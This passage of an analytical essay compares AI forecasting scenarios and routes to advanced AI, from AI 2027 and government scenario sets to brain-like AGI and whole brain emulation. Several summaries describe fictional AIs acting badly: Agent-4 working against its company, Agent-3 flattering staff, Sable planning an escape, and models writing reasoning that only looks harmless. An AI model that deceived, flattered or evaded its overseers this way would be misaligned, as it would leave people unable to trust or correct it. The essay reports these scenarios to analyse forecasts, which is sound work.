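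Researchers at Meta published a version of neuralese in 2024. Kokotajlo and colleagues guessed that the leading companies had not adopted it because it makes training slow. A network normally learns to predict every word of a sentence at once, because the whole sentence is already known, but with neuralese each prediction has to wait for the one before. They expected companies to accept the slowdown by about April 2027, as pretraining became a smaller share of the work and the techniques improved.

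The other discovery is a much better way to do iterated distillation and amplification. OpenBrain has a model produce better work by letting it think for a long time, use tools and consult other copies. OpenBrain then trains a new model to produce work of that quality directly, and repeats the cycle. DeepMind's AlphaGo had improved in roughly this way, learning from the better moves that a search program found. In 2025 the method worked mainly where a computer could check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. In the story, Agent-3 becomes good enough at judging work to extend the method to tasks without a clear answer.

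In AI 2027, the fictional company OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. Research goes only four times faster because the company doesn't have enough computers to test all the ideas. Agent-3 knows a great deal about the human brain and machine learning, and its research produces Agent-4, which needs about 4,000 times as much computation to learn as a brain does. Earlier language models needed many orders of magnitude more. So in the story, research done by language models brings the goal of the brain-inspired route much closer.

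Agent-4 then works out how its own network operates by starting with tiny networks, extending its methods to larger ones, and finally applying them to itself. Kokotajlo and colleagues give two reasons why this might make a model smarter. Ordinary training makes many small changes, each of which has to help immediately, so it can get stuck with a poor design. Networks also tend to learn many special tricks where one general procedure would do, so an engineer who understood them could build in something like a perfect calculator. The result, Agent-5, is a cross between a neural network and a traditional program. The scenario calls it "arguably a completely new paradigm", and it has much in common with the hybrid systems that people once proposed building directly.

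*AI 2027* contains more than one kind of machine, and it argues that language models will come first. If thousands of copies of a language model can do AI research, they will probably find whatever human researchers would have found, and sooner. The argument depends on language models reaching the level of Agent-2 or Agent-3. If they stall before that, they will not be able to invent their successors, and people will have to look for another method at a human pace.

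The descriptions of new methods also get vaguer as the story goes on. Kokotajlo and colleagues could already read about neuralese and iterated distillation in 2025, although in the story AI agents make them work. The story describes the improvements that lead to Agent-4 only as "substantial algorithmic strides". No writer could describe an algorithm that hasn't been discovered, but this leaves the story's case for a change of paradigm resting mostly on the assumption that very fast research will produce one.

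The starting system also shapes the politics, because people can copy it like any other software and it needs enormous buildings full of chips. China steals Agent-2 by copying a file of about three terabytes in pieces from some 25 servers in under two hours. Officials weighing a treaty consider monitoring data centres, because large ones are hard to hide. Kokotajlo later told 80,000 Hours that if one to five companies each ran a million copies of their few smartest models, about ten minds would decide almost everything.

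The scenario has two endings, both of which start from the same language models. They split in October 2027 over whether OpenBrain should stop using Agent-4 after evidence emerges that it is working against the company. In one ending, a committee votes 6–4 to keep using it, and by 2030 AI has killed nearly everyone. Robots scan the victims' brains for storage, which is the closest the story comes to brain emulation. In the other, the committee votes to stop, and researchers build a less capable model that reasons in English so that they can follow its reasoning.

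### What if language models are not enough?

The main narrative gives no probability for that. The doubt comes up once, when staff ask Agent-3 about the AI race. Agent-3, which by then tends to tell people what they want to hear, mentions "serious theoretical concerns" about scaling current methods but adds that they seem to be working well so far.

The uncertainty Kokotajlo and colleagues express is mostly about speed. They thought the progress they describe for 2027, from a good research engineer to a machine better than everyone at everything, might plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. They gave 2027 as their most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, and by July 2025 a revision of the forecast had moved the median back by a year and a half.

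AI 2027 also considers three ways things could go if neuralese never catches on, and in all of them the AI is still a language model. Models might learn to think in an artificial language that is efficient but hard for people to read, or developers might train them to write reasoning that merely looks harmless. Or models might still think in honest English when they automate research, which would make the story much more optimistic.

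These forecasts could include an approach other than language models only as a change in the speed of progress. Much like Cotra, Kokotajlo and colleagues count a change of paradigm, such as the earlier one from game-playing agents to language models, as algorithmic progress. A reader who sees a median of 2030 therefore cannot tell how much of the probability after that date comes from slow scaling and how much from scaling failing. A government would want to know, because it could spend the extra years watching the same companies if scaling is slow but might need to watch different ones if it fails.

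### The 2026 grades

Kokotajlo and colleagues made unusually specific forecasts for 2025, the first year of their scenario. They forecast that agents in mid-2025 would score 65% on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, and 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of software problems. They expected AI companies' revenue to triple over the year, OpenBrain's value to reach $1 trillion, and annual spending on data centres to double to $400 billion.

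Lifland and Kokotajlo graded these and other predictions in February 2026. They concluded that progress on the numerical predictions had run at roughly 65% of the pace in the story, while most of the qualitative predictions were on track. In the story, the first superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would arrive after about 35 months, around March 2028.

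The financial forecasts were fairly accurate. Sherwood News reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue grew from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025. The four largest American technology companies made about $410 billion in capital investments in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, though not all of that went on data centres. The valuation forecast was a little early, since Reuters put OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026.

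The software forecast was too high. The best scores on SWE-bench Verified in the summer of 2025 were about 75%, but part of the shortfall probably came from faults in the benchmark. According to The Decoder, OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems in February 2026 and found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that reject correct answers. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, so 85% may have been close to the highest score a model could fairly get.

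In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. This fits the direction of AI 2027 fairly well, since companies did aim their models at AI research, but it does not show that the scenario's later multipliers are right. Kokotajlo and colleagues had described the part up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than the rest, because they based it on trends in computation, algorithms and test scores.

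### Stories published since

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares included an AI takeover story in their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A fictional company, Galvanic, develops Sable, a model that has long-term memory, reasons mostly in vectors, whereas current models use English, and gets smarter when it runs on more chips at once. Galvanic runs Sable on 200,000 chips to work on famous math problems, and Sable uses some of that time to plan an escape. Later it learns enough about its own mind to improve itself.

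Yudkowsky and Soares say that they can predict the disaster but not the path to it, and that real events would differ from their story. Even so, they made Sable, the AI in the story, a modified language model. In 2021 Yudkowsky had expected somebody to find a method that would make calculations based on existing networks irrelevant. Sable does not show that he had changed his mind, because a story for general readers is easier to follow if it begins with a machine they already know.

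In February 2026, Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a financial scenario written as a report from June 2028. It became one of the most widely discussed scenarios of the year. In it, companies use improved coding agents to replace office workers and spend the savings on more AI, while the people who lost their jobs spend less, so the economy shrinks. The scenario requires only better versions of the agents on sale in late 2025, not a breakthrough.

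| Story | Starting system | What drives progress | Does the technical basis change? | Branch from another route? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What 2026 looks like* | GPT-3 | Larger models, linked model calls | Developers add methods from game-playing agents | No |
| *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* | Networks that evolve in simulated games | Evolutionary search, then stolen computers | Yes, the AI redesigns itself | The whole story starts from one |
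| *Situational Awareness* | GPT-4 | Computation and algorithms, then automated researchers | Chatbots become agents, with unspecified new algorithms later | No |
| *AI 2027* | Text-trained agents of 2025 | Computation, then AI research by AI | Neuralese in 2027, then a network partly rewritten as code | No, the endings split over slowing down |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Language model with memory and wordless reasoning | More chips at once, then self-improvement | Yes, late in the story | No |
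| *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* | Coding agents of late 2025 | Firms replacing staff | No | No |

### What a dated story needs

Gwern's story is the only one of the six that doesn't begin with language models, and the only one without a real date. Six stories are too few to establish a connection between the two, but there are good reasons to expect one.

Kokotajlo told Collier that for *AI 2027* his team started in the present and made their best guess about the near future. A scenario written this way has to begin with a system that exists, and in both 2021 and 2025 the systems nearest to doing general work were language models. The writer also needs a rate of progress to predict the next year. Language models have published figures over time for training cost, test scores and the length of task they can complete. Whole brain emulation and Byrnes's undiscovered core of intelligence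 have no comparable figures.

Writing a scenario year by year also biases it against changes that are unlikely in any one year. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that some other approach overtakes language models. The chance that this happens within ten years is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. But a writer who chooses the most plausible continuation each year will reasonably leave the change out all ten times, because in any one year it is 95% likely not to happen. The finished story could be the best single guess and still omit something with a 40% chance of happening. The bias is smaller for *AI 2027*, where the important events happen within three years and the same 5% would add up to only 14%.

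Focusing on language models is also partly justified in scenarios that cover only a few years. A new kind of AI would need chips, money and trained researchers before it could compete, and could hardly get all of them by 2027 without anyone noticing. This argument is much weaker for a scenario that runs to 2040.

Despite this bias, the form produces claims that people can check. Bostrom's chapter on paths to superintelligence contains little that a reader could have marked right or wrong after a year. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded *AI 2027* after ten months and found that progress had been slower than they predicted. Dates and numbers also make a story easier to argue with. Critics could say exactly which month they found implausible, and the errors in the 2021 story, such as the one about Diplomacy, are informative because Kokotajlo committed to a year and a method. But the grades for *AI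 2027*, like METR's trend, measure only language models.

Kokotajlo and colleagues planned to give thousands of dollars in prizes for alternative scenarios, and invited readers to branch off wherever AI 2027 first seemed to go wrong. Someone who expects a different kind of AI could write such a branch. They could keep the first two years and have the agents' progress stop at tasks that take a person a month. They would then have to say which laboratory has something better, what it can already do, and why investors would pay for it.

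## Scenario work after 2020 that kept other routes

Scenario work after GPT-3 still included other routes to advanced AI, but mostly outside the widely read scenarios. A research group mapped these routes in 2021, government planners have mentioned them in passing, and Steven Byrnes based an entire scenario on one of them in 2025.

### A map with seven paths

In 2021 a group that included the researchers David Manheim and Ross Gruetzemacher set out to draw the argument about dangerous AI as one large diagram, in a project called Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR). They wanted people who disagreed about the danger to be able to find the question, or "crux", that divided them.

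One part of the diagram covers the paths to high-level machine intelligence, meaning roughly machines that can do almost all the information work people do in the economy. Daniel Eth, who had argued for brain emulation in 2017, wrote up this part. It has seven paths:

- deep learning as it stood in 2021, plus the ordinary improvements researchers would make anyway
- evolutionary search, which needs a rich enough simulated environment
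- hybrid systems
- designs from cognitive science, which build in abilities that people seem to start life with
- whole brain emulation, which needs good enough brain scanning
- neuromorphic AI
- any other method

The map groups language models under its first path, with game-playing agents and anything else that learns with large networks. It keeps the routes that scenario writers dropped when they narrowed to deep learning, but it doesn't separate text pretraining from the rest of deep learning.

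Each path requires that the hardware be available and that the software work. The group checked hardware availability much as Ajeya Cotra did, while the software question has different cruxes for each path. The group combined the paths by asking when the first of them would succeed. It also made two estimates that don't use the paths, one from analogies with other developments and one from the pace of automation and progress in parts of AI.

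An example with invented numbers illustrates what this adds to a model like Bio Anchors. Suppose that by 2045 deep learning has a 60% chance of success, hybrids 15%, neuromorphic AI 10% and emulation 2%. If the paths were independent, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 1 − (0.4 × 0.85 × 0.9 × 0.98), or about 70%. The other routes add only ten percentage points. But if deep learning failed, they would still leave a 25% chance of success, while a forecast based on deep learning alone would give no estimate.

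The paths aren't independent. Cheaper chips help nearly all of them, and better neuroscience helps at least two. If one path fails, another could also become more likely, because thousands of researchers would need something else to work on.

The group published a summary report in 2022, along with a software version of the diagram that could take probabilities. The project seems to have gone little further, and it never produced a forecast as widely quoted as Cotra's. This is probably because someone who wanted a date could get one from Bio Anchors, while MTAIR gave them a long list of questions to answer first. MTAIR also maps arguments and contains no stories, so a ministry would have had to write its own scenarios to test a policy against it.

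### Scenarios for ministers

Governments began writing scenarios after ChatGPT's release. The most detailed come from the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises ministers. It first published on the subject in October 2023, just before an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park.

The background paper, *Future risks of frontier AI*, draws on more than 50 experts. Its subject is "frontier AI", which the government defined as general-purpose models at least as capable as the best of the day. That definition would cover any route to advanced AI. The paper notes that in 2023 the term mostly meant very large transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3, and that these were only one kind of AI. It predicts that new approaches to general ability will emerge, perhaps from combinations of narrower models.

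The experts disagreed about how to get from those models to AGI. Some thought that more computation, data and money would be enough with existing designs. Others thought that scaling was bound to reach a limit, and that developers would need new designs, algorithms and hardware just to keep up the pace. Their estimates for the first AGI ranged from 2025 to 2070, or never. This disagreement looks like an obvious candidate for a scenario axis because it is important and far from settled.

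GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) did not treat the technical route to advanced AI as a separate uncertainty. The team listed 27 smaller uncertainties and grouped them into five large ones: capability, access, safety, use and geopolitics. Two extremes for each gave 32 combinations. The team removed the ones that made little sense, which left 13, and experts voted for the final five. Of the 27 uncertainties, the closest to the technical route were "system design and complexity", which the team placed under ownership and access, and "developments in other technologies".

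Two of the five stories touch on the route indirectly. In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", open-source developers overtake the big companies in the late 2020s by linking many AI systems and software tools together, which takes less computation and data than training one enormous model. This changes who builds advanced AI and how, but the linked systems are presumably language models, so the scenario would probably not work without text pretraining. In "AI Disappoints", progress is slower than people hoped and investors start looking for the next big development, which the summary doesn't specify.

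In June 2026 the team published an update, GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). They reviewed the old uncertainties, decided that they still held up, and made small changes, including a separate axis for job losses. The new set again has five stories:

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | What sets the pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better than people at a minority of mental tasks | Shortages of computation and good data, and the limits of current designs |
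| Open Frontier | The same | A conflict that disrupts the supply of chips |
| Augmented Growth | As good as most people at most mental tasks | Scaling of existing designs, better algorithms, and better software around the models |
| Transformation Economy | The same | The same |
| Take-Off | Better than experts at nearly all mental tasks | AI that automates AI research, plus more scaling |

All three stories in which AI does well rely on existing designs. The limits of those designs come up only in Slow Burn, as one of three causes of the slowdown. New designs come up after the story has ended, in a short outlook towards 2040. There the team wrote that the slowdown would suggest AI needs fundamentally new architectures, and that developers might find some that depend less on scaling. In that case, they wrote, organisations would either have had more time to prepare or be caught off guard.

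The GO-Science scenarios include a different approach to AI, but none is devoted to it, and it mostly represents a delay. In their evidence annex, GO-Science say that if AI needs a major change of paradigm, AGI may come significantly later than 2030. That is a reasonable guess, since the team were writing less than four years before the scenarios end. But they treat the need for a new idea as a reason for delay without considering what that idea would be like.

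The two slow scenarios have the same capability score, 1 out of 5, and describe nearly the same AI abilities, but their causes differ. A shortage of chips would hold back almost every way of building AI, whereas the limits of current designs would hold back language models and send researchers looking for other approaches. Using a stall to represent every alternative hides this difference. The forecasts behind *AI 2027* also blur the two causes.

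The assumed route also affects which futures look coherent. One story in the 2023 set had top scores for both capability and access, but in the 2026 set, the only story with a top score for access has the lowest score for capability. The team reasons that very capable AI would probably come from leading companies with vast amounts of data and computation, which would then control who can use it. That is sensible if the AI is a language model. If a small group could build advanced AI cheaply, high capability and wide access would naturally go together, but a consistency check based on today's industry is likely to mark that combination as implausible.

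The set narrowed again when the Department of Health and Social Care adapted it for the health service. The department treated high AI capability as a baseline and kept Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It dropped the other two scenarios, including the only one with new designs. This is defensible for hospital planning, where what the AI can do matters more than how it works, but this one adaptation completely removed a route that was already marginal.

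GO-Science also advises departments to test their plans against shocks, including events nobody expects. Its examples are checks on AI systems failing, the big technology companies losing their lead, and every country agreeing on safety standards. None of these involves a new way of building AI, though such a change could easily cause the second.

The international reports on AI safety are weaker evidence, because they are mainly risk assessments rather than scenario exercises. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) concludes that the future of general-purpose AI is very uncertain, and that the risks will depend on how fast it improves, how developers and regulators reduce the dangers, what governments and societies decide, and how well countries coordinate. It does not list the technical route among these factors. The *International AI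 Safety Report 2026* (2026) narrowed its scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The terms "general-purpose AI" and "frontier AI" both describe what a system can do and leave open how it was built. But a report about risks at today's frontier will nearly always be about language models, whatever its writers think of the alternatives.

### Byrnes's brain-like AGI

Byrnes is the clearest example of someone whose scenario still depends on another route to advanced AI. *Foom & Doom 1*, posted in June 2025, defends a version of Yudkowsky's old fast-takeoff scenario. Byrnes expects that no language model, even one that handles images, learns by reinforcement and uses tools, will ever be able to do something like found a company and grow it to a billion dollars of revenue a year without human help. He doesn't argue for this in the post, but thinks people will find out fairly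 soon whether he is right.

Byrnes expects the first superintelligence to be what he calls "brain-like AGI", an AI that learns like the human cortex, the brain's outer layer. Nobody yet knows how the cortex's learning method works, but he argues that it must be fairly general, because people with the same basic brain invented farming, computers and rockets without anyone redesigning that brain for each job.

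His numbers are far from those in *AI 2027*. He thinks a brain-like AGI could learn from scratch with a thousandth of the computation developers used for language models in 2022. Relative to GPT-4, that would be 2 × 10²² FLOP or less. Ten Nvidia H100 chips, at roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, could perform that much computation in about 23 days, which fits his guess that training would take a couple of weeks.

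He also thinks it would take very little research, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years, to get from the point where the new method looks irrelevant to the point where it produces superintelligence. By his reading, AI systems in *AI 2027* do millions of person-years of research to cross the same gap. He expects the transition to take between zero and two calendar years. At the low end, a single training run might take the system from seeming irrelevant to being far more capable than people within a week.

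Both scenarios are fast, but for opposite reasons. Byrnes explains the difference with a formula of Bostrom's:

rate of change of intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort put into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to improve. In *AI 2027*, improvement keeps getting harder, but the number and quality of AI researchers grow even faster. In Byrnes's scenario, improvement is easy once the method works at all, so progress is quick even if only a few people are working on it. The AI may well start improving itself later, after the dangerous part is over.

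The low figure for research depends on when people would first notice the new method. Language models learn by imitating human text, so they became useful early, though Byrnes expects them to have trouble going far beyond what people already know. A brain-like learner would start from nothing, as AlphaZero did. He thinks anything that kept it from becoming superintelligent would also keep it from using language or doing valuable work. It would also be competing with language models, so few people would pay attention until it did something those models couldn't. He expects most of the work to happen while the method is obscure, and superintelligence to arrive in a world much like today's, with cheaper and better chatbots.

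The obvious objection is that somebody would already have found such a powerful method. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with a lot of money at stake. He offers a few exceptions, including wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin, which people could have invented years earlier. These are small inventions compared with a theory of the cortex, so they add little to his case, which depends mainly on the example of the brain.

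He also responds to the argument in *AI 2027* that language models will discover whatever method comes next. He expects them to help researchers as search engines and code libraries do, but not to do the research themselves. OpenAI's "automated research intern" of September 2026 is evidence against that comparison, though the evidence comes only from OpenAI's own measurements. He adds that even if he is wrong, he is interested in the period after the new method arrives, and most safety researchers are already studying the period before it.

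He gives a loose timeline of "probably 5 to 25 years", so roughly 2030 to 2050. A year-by-year story would be hard to write from his account, because nothing very noticeable happens in it until shortly before the end.

### How many people still expect another route

Byrnes estimates that "probably >95%" of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. He includes nearly everyone at the leading AI companies, the government AI safety institutes and several think tanks. On the Alignment Forum, a site where safety researchers publish, he had to scroll past 20 posts before finding one that wasn't about today's language models or premised on scaling them up.

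This is an impression, not a survey. If one post in ten had been about something else, he would still have had a 12% chance of seeing 20 in a row that weren't. Counting posts also measures what people study, which can differ from what they expect to work, as Christiano's 2016 argument shows. The true figure for what people believe could be well below 95%.

He also says that many of these people, when asked directly, agree that AI methods might change in important ways before superintelligence, but that on any other question about the future, "they'll answer as if they expect no such change". GO-Science's 2026 scenarios fit this description rather well. The team allowed for new architectures in an outlook and an annex, but wrote all three high-capability scenarios without them. If this pattern is common, a survey asking whether another route is possible would find a lot of agreement and miss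 the narrowing.

Some of the replies support him. One reader admitted that discussion had focused so heavily on language models that they had stopped thinking about other kinds of AGI. But the commenter who wrote the most detailed criticism said that they did not feel strongly that language models would scale to superintelligence, and that little of their view depended on it. They expected a takeoff of perhaps six months to a few years under almost any method. Such people use language models to describe the future partly for convenience, because they think progress would follow a similar curve anyway.

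### Would weak versions come first?

The commenter's detailed criticism was that people will have a worse brain-like AGI before anyone has a complete one. Developers would combine the worse one with language models, and the result would more or less fit existing trends, possibly bending them upwards. More than a year before anybody could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, somebody with a huge cluster would train a less efficient system that could automate large parts of AI research.

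A simple core of intelligence wouldn't rule this out. The commenter thought the core of a modern language model would fit in a 30-page guide, and researchers still took many years to get this far.

They also used Byrnes's example of Go to argue against him. If "skilled" means two standard deviations above the median player and "strongly superhuman" means 7.5, the climb between them is 5.5 standard deviations. AlphaZero-like systems gained something like two to four standard deviations for each tenfold increase in computation, so the commenter estimated that the climb would take 30 to 300 times the computation. They expected slower gains in practice for AI that matches the best people, about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. At that rate, the whole climb would take 10^(5.5/1.2), or nearly 40,000 times the computation, too much for a developer with a gaming chip to skip over.

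Byrnes accepted that there will be weaker versions, but replied that they won't do anything impressive that language models can't already do, so nobody outside the field will have reason to care about them until the work is almost finished. He was also sceptical about adding pieces of the brain's design to language models. He thinks the cortex is the piece that matters, and that language-model developers already know about the others and use the ones that help.

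Byrnes also doubted that imitation would help a brain-like learner. If Bob tells Alice something she doesn't understand, Alice says "huh?" and asks about it. A language model trained on Bob's remark would learn to repeat it in similar situations. Byrnes thought that giving Alice this habit would get in the way of her understanding. The commenter answered that language models do more than repeat, since training on other people's code makes them better at many unrelated tasks. The commenter added that people also learn a great deal from watching others, but have seen far less data than the models.

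Byrnes then compared language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, which were decent players until a better method overtook them. The commenter pointed out that this comparison supports the other side, because it suggests that advanced AI would arrive by a new route but not without warning. Language models would first do a large share of human work, and a new method would then surpass the best people over a year or two, using enormous amounts of computation.

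Another commenter argued that because natural selection works by small steps, each of which has to be useful, the brain must consist of many parts that were each worth having, so partial copies of it should work a little. The reply was that engineers might not copy the parts in the order they evolved. Someone who takes apart a modern steam engine and rebuilds it one piece at a time may have nothing that runs until the last piece goes in.

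This seems right, but the disagreement then depends on how useful half a cortex would be to a company that already has a good language model, which nobody knows yet. If it would be quite useful, the new route should show up in product releases and test scores before it becomes dangerous, and scenario writers lose less by leaving it out. If Byrnes is right, the route would look like a toy in a few research papers until a year or two before superintelligence.

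## Whole brain emulation, a route that left the scenarios

A whole brain emulation would be a copy of one particular adult, including their memories, unlike Byrnes's brain-like AGI, which would start out knowing nothing. Emulation was one of Bostrom's five paths to superintelligence in 2014, and 29% of the respondents to his poll with Müller selected it. Since then it has been reduced to an appendix in the RAND report and one of seven paths on the MTAIR map. None of the widely read scenarios written after GPT-3 starts from it.

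### The 2008 roadmap

Emulation once had a more detailed plan than any other route. In May 2007 the Future of Humanity Institute held a two-day workshop in Oxford for experts in neuroscience, brain scanning and computing. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) then described what engineers would have to build and divided the work into three steps.

1. Scan. Technicians preserve a brain, cut it into very thin slices and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. The workshop settled on a resolution of about 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres, because the thinnest nerve fibres are only about 50 nanometres across.
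2. Translate. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, finds the synapses, and estimates how each part behaves.
3. Simulate. A computer runs the resulting model, with a simulated body and surroundings so that it has something to see and do.

Sandberg and Bostrom thought that to emulate a brain, engineers would need only a list of its parts and the rules for how each part changes from moment to moment, and that thinking should then emerge by itself.

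Emulating a person's brain differs from imitating their behavior. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could copy the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation would find the memory or report that it had none.

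The plan depends on an assumption called scale separation. A programmer can predict what a computer will do without following its electrons, and Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that the brain also has some level of detail below which a simple rule can replace the fine structure. They accepted that emulation is impossible if no such level exists. In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants guessed that the right level was one of these three:

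| Level of detail | What the computer keeps track of | FLOP per second | Earliest year at $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking network | Each neuron's firing and the state of each synapse | 10¹⁸ | 2042 or 2019 |
| Electrophysiology | Also voltages and ion channels in each small section of a neuron | 10²² | 2068 or 2033 |
| Metabolome | Also the concentrations of chemicals in each section | 10²⁵ | 2087 or 2044 |

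The middle figure assumes 10¹⁵ sections, each updated 10⁴ times a second at 10³ operations per update, for a total of 10²² operations a second. In the last column, the later year follows price trends for ordinary computers, and the earlier year follows the faster trend for supercomputers. A project with $1 billion could start 19 years sooner on the ordinary trend or 11 years sooner on the supercomputer trend, which for the middle level means 2049 or 2022. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if the middle level is enough, human emulation should be possible before mid-century, and emulation of simple mammals one or two decades earlier.

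They also thought emulation was easier to forecast than AI, because it had a well-defined goal that engineers might reach by extending existing technology, while AI researchers had no clear measure of how far they were from success. By 2020 the scaling laws had given researchers something closer to such a measure for language models, and METR's time horizons later gave them another.

### The Age of Em

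The workshop deliberately left out economics, ethics and law. The economist Robin Hanson, one of its participants, covered the economics in *The Age of Em* (2016), where an "em" is an emulated person. The book is the fullest scenario based on whole brain emulation.

In Eth's summary, the book describes the period after it becomes cheaper to rent an em than to pay a human for the same work. Firms can copy a trained em, while a human worker takes two decades to raise and educate, so ems multiply quickly and take over almost all labour. Wages would presumably fall towards the cost of running one more copy. Firms copy the most profitable minds and also choose how to train and alter ems based on profit.

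Hanson expects the typical em to be smarter, more patient and keener on work than most people today, and to make fewer mistakes. He also expects, on weaker evidence, that ems will be more law-abiding, better at coordinating and more concerned with preparing for disasters. He estimates that they might generally think about 1,000 times as fast as humans, so a year of thought would take less than nine hours. He considers a million times as fast possible for some ems, which would shorten the year to about half a minute.

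Hanson assumed that the technology existed and used established economics, psychology and sociology to work out what kind of society would follow, rather than writing a story with dated events. He could do this because an emulation is still a human mind, and researchers know a lot about how people respond to pay, rank and deadlines. People who write about future language models have no comparable science to draw on.

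Eth noticed that the book implicitly assumes emulation comes long before any other AGI. Ems have to become cheap and the economy has to settle around them before anyone builds a better machine, even with ems working on the problem. That was a strong assumption in 2016, and few forecasters would accept it now.

### Maps of small brains

The first step has gone quite well since 2008, and so has the part of the second step that turns images into a wiring diagram. Neuroscientists call a complete diagram of a brain's neurons and their connections a connectome.

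| Tissue | Neurons | Synapses | State of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | About 5,000 | Complete since 1986 |
| Female fly, brain | About 140,000 | About 50 million | Complete, 2024 |
| Male fly, brain and nerve cord | 166,700 | Over 300 million | Complete, 2026 |
| Mouse, one cubic millimetre of cortex | About 120,000 | 523 million | Published in 2025, only partly checked by people |
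| Human, whole brain | About 86 billion | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | Less than a millionth scanned at this resolution |

The newest result is the male fly connectome, which an international team published on 3 September. It is the largest whole-brain connectome so far, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). It also includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, still joined to the brain through an intact neck, so researchers can follow a signal from the eyes to the legs. The synapse total comes from The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain*. Much of the difference between the two flies' totals probably comes from how the teams counted.

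A human brain has roughly half a million times as many neurons as the male fly. Software did most of the tracing for the fly, but the team still needed 44 person-years to finish the map. At that rate, a mouse brain would take about 18,000 person-years and a human brain about 23 million.

Labour per neuron has been falling, though. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the worm's connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and that recent work on young zebrafish costs about $100. This 165-fold drop took about 40 years, so the cost halved roughly every five years. At $100 a neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. If the cost kept halving every five years, mapping a human brain would not fall to $1 billion until the 2090s.

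This extrapolation is rough and could be too high or too low. Mammalian neurons are larger and more tangled than a fish's, so they cost more to trace. But the newest software makes about a tenth as many important errors as earlier methods did, which cuts the cost of checking to about that of taking the images. Expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue until an ordinary light microscope can resolve the synapses, may turn out much cheaper for large brains.

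Storing the images is also a problem. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the raw data for a human brain would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes), roughly in line with the one zettabyte Sandberg and Bostrom estimated in 2008.

### Running the fly

The simulations are less advanced than the maps. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the female connectome into a very simple working model. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that they gave every neuron the same electrical properties. They set the strength of each connection by multiplying its number of synapses by a single constant, which they found by trial and error, and made it positive if the sending neuron excites and negative if it inhibits.

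When Shiu's team activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the model correctly predicted which other neurons respond to taste and which ones a fly needs to start feeding. The model was crude, so its success is decent evidence that wiring alone determines a good deal of what a fly does.

In March 2026 a startup, Eon Systems, connected a version of this model to a simulated fly body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain, with 70 million neurons, within two years. Eon's chief executive appeared to confirm on social media that the company had uploaded a fly. Carboncopies, a group that promotes brain emulation, objected that such claims need agreed definitions and tests. Eon's own technical post, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes the fly as a work in progress and a first step.

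The male connectome set off another round in September, with videos of fly brains apparently playing computer games. Mineault looked at the projects whose code he could find and concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly. One video showed a fly playing the rhythm game Beat Saber, but its creator had trained the simulated fly on a single track and said it could not play others. In other projects, people had added so much trainable software that the fly's wiring hardly mattered.

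A connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but it leaves out how much current each synapse passes, how long the signal takes and how the neurons behave electrically. Researchers have to measure these in living animals or guess them. The worm illustrates the problem. OpenWorm's volunteers have been building a simulated worm since 2011, and it can crawl but cannot yet learn or follow a scent. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which other researchers stimulated worm neurons one at a time and measured the response across more than 23,000 pairs. The signals often did not follow the wiring, because worm neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses.

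If chemical signals outside the synapses matter as much in people, the roadmap's spiking network level will not be enough. Its metabolome level may be enough, but would take ten million times the computation. Flies may also be an unusually easy case. Mineault notes that their brains are wired much alike from one fly to the next, whereas much of the function of a mammal's cortex comes from learning.

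Recording from living brains is probably the hardest of the remaining problems. Microscopists can take as long as they need to image a dead brain, but neurons in a living one have to be recorded while they fire. The best recordings so far that distinguish individual cells capture about 80% of a young zebrafish's neurons at once, or half of a worm's, and they are too slow to catch individual signals. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording whole mammal brains to stay out of reach for the foreseeable future. They recommend learning how structure determines function in small animals and applying the rule to larger ones, but nobody knows yet whether it would carry over.

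Computing power is a smaller obstacle than it was when Sandberg and Bostrom treated it as a serious one. A thousand H100 chips could supply the 10¹⁸ FLOP per second that they estimated for a spiking network the size of a human brain. Their middle level of detail would still take about ten million chips.

### Why writers stopped expecting it first

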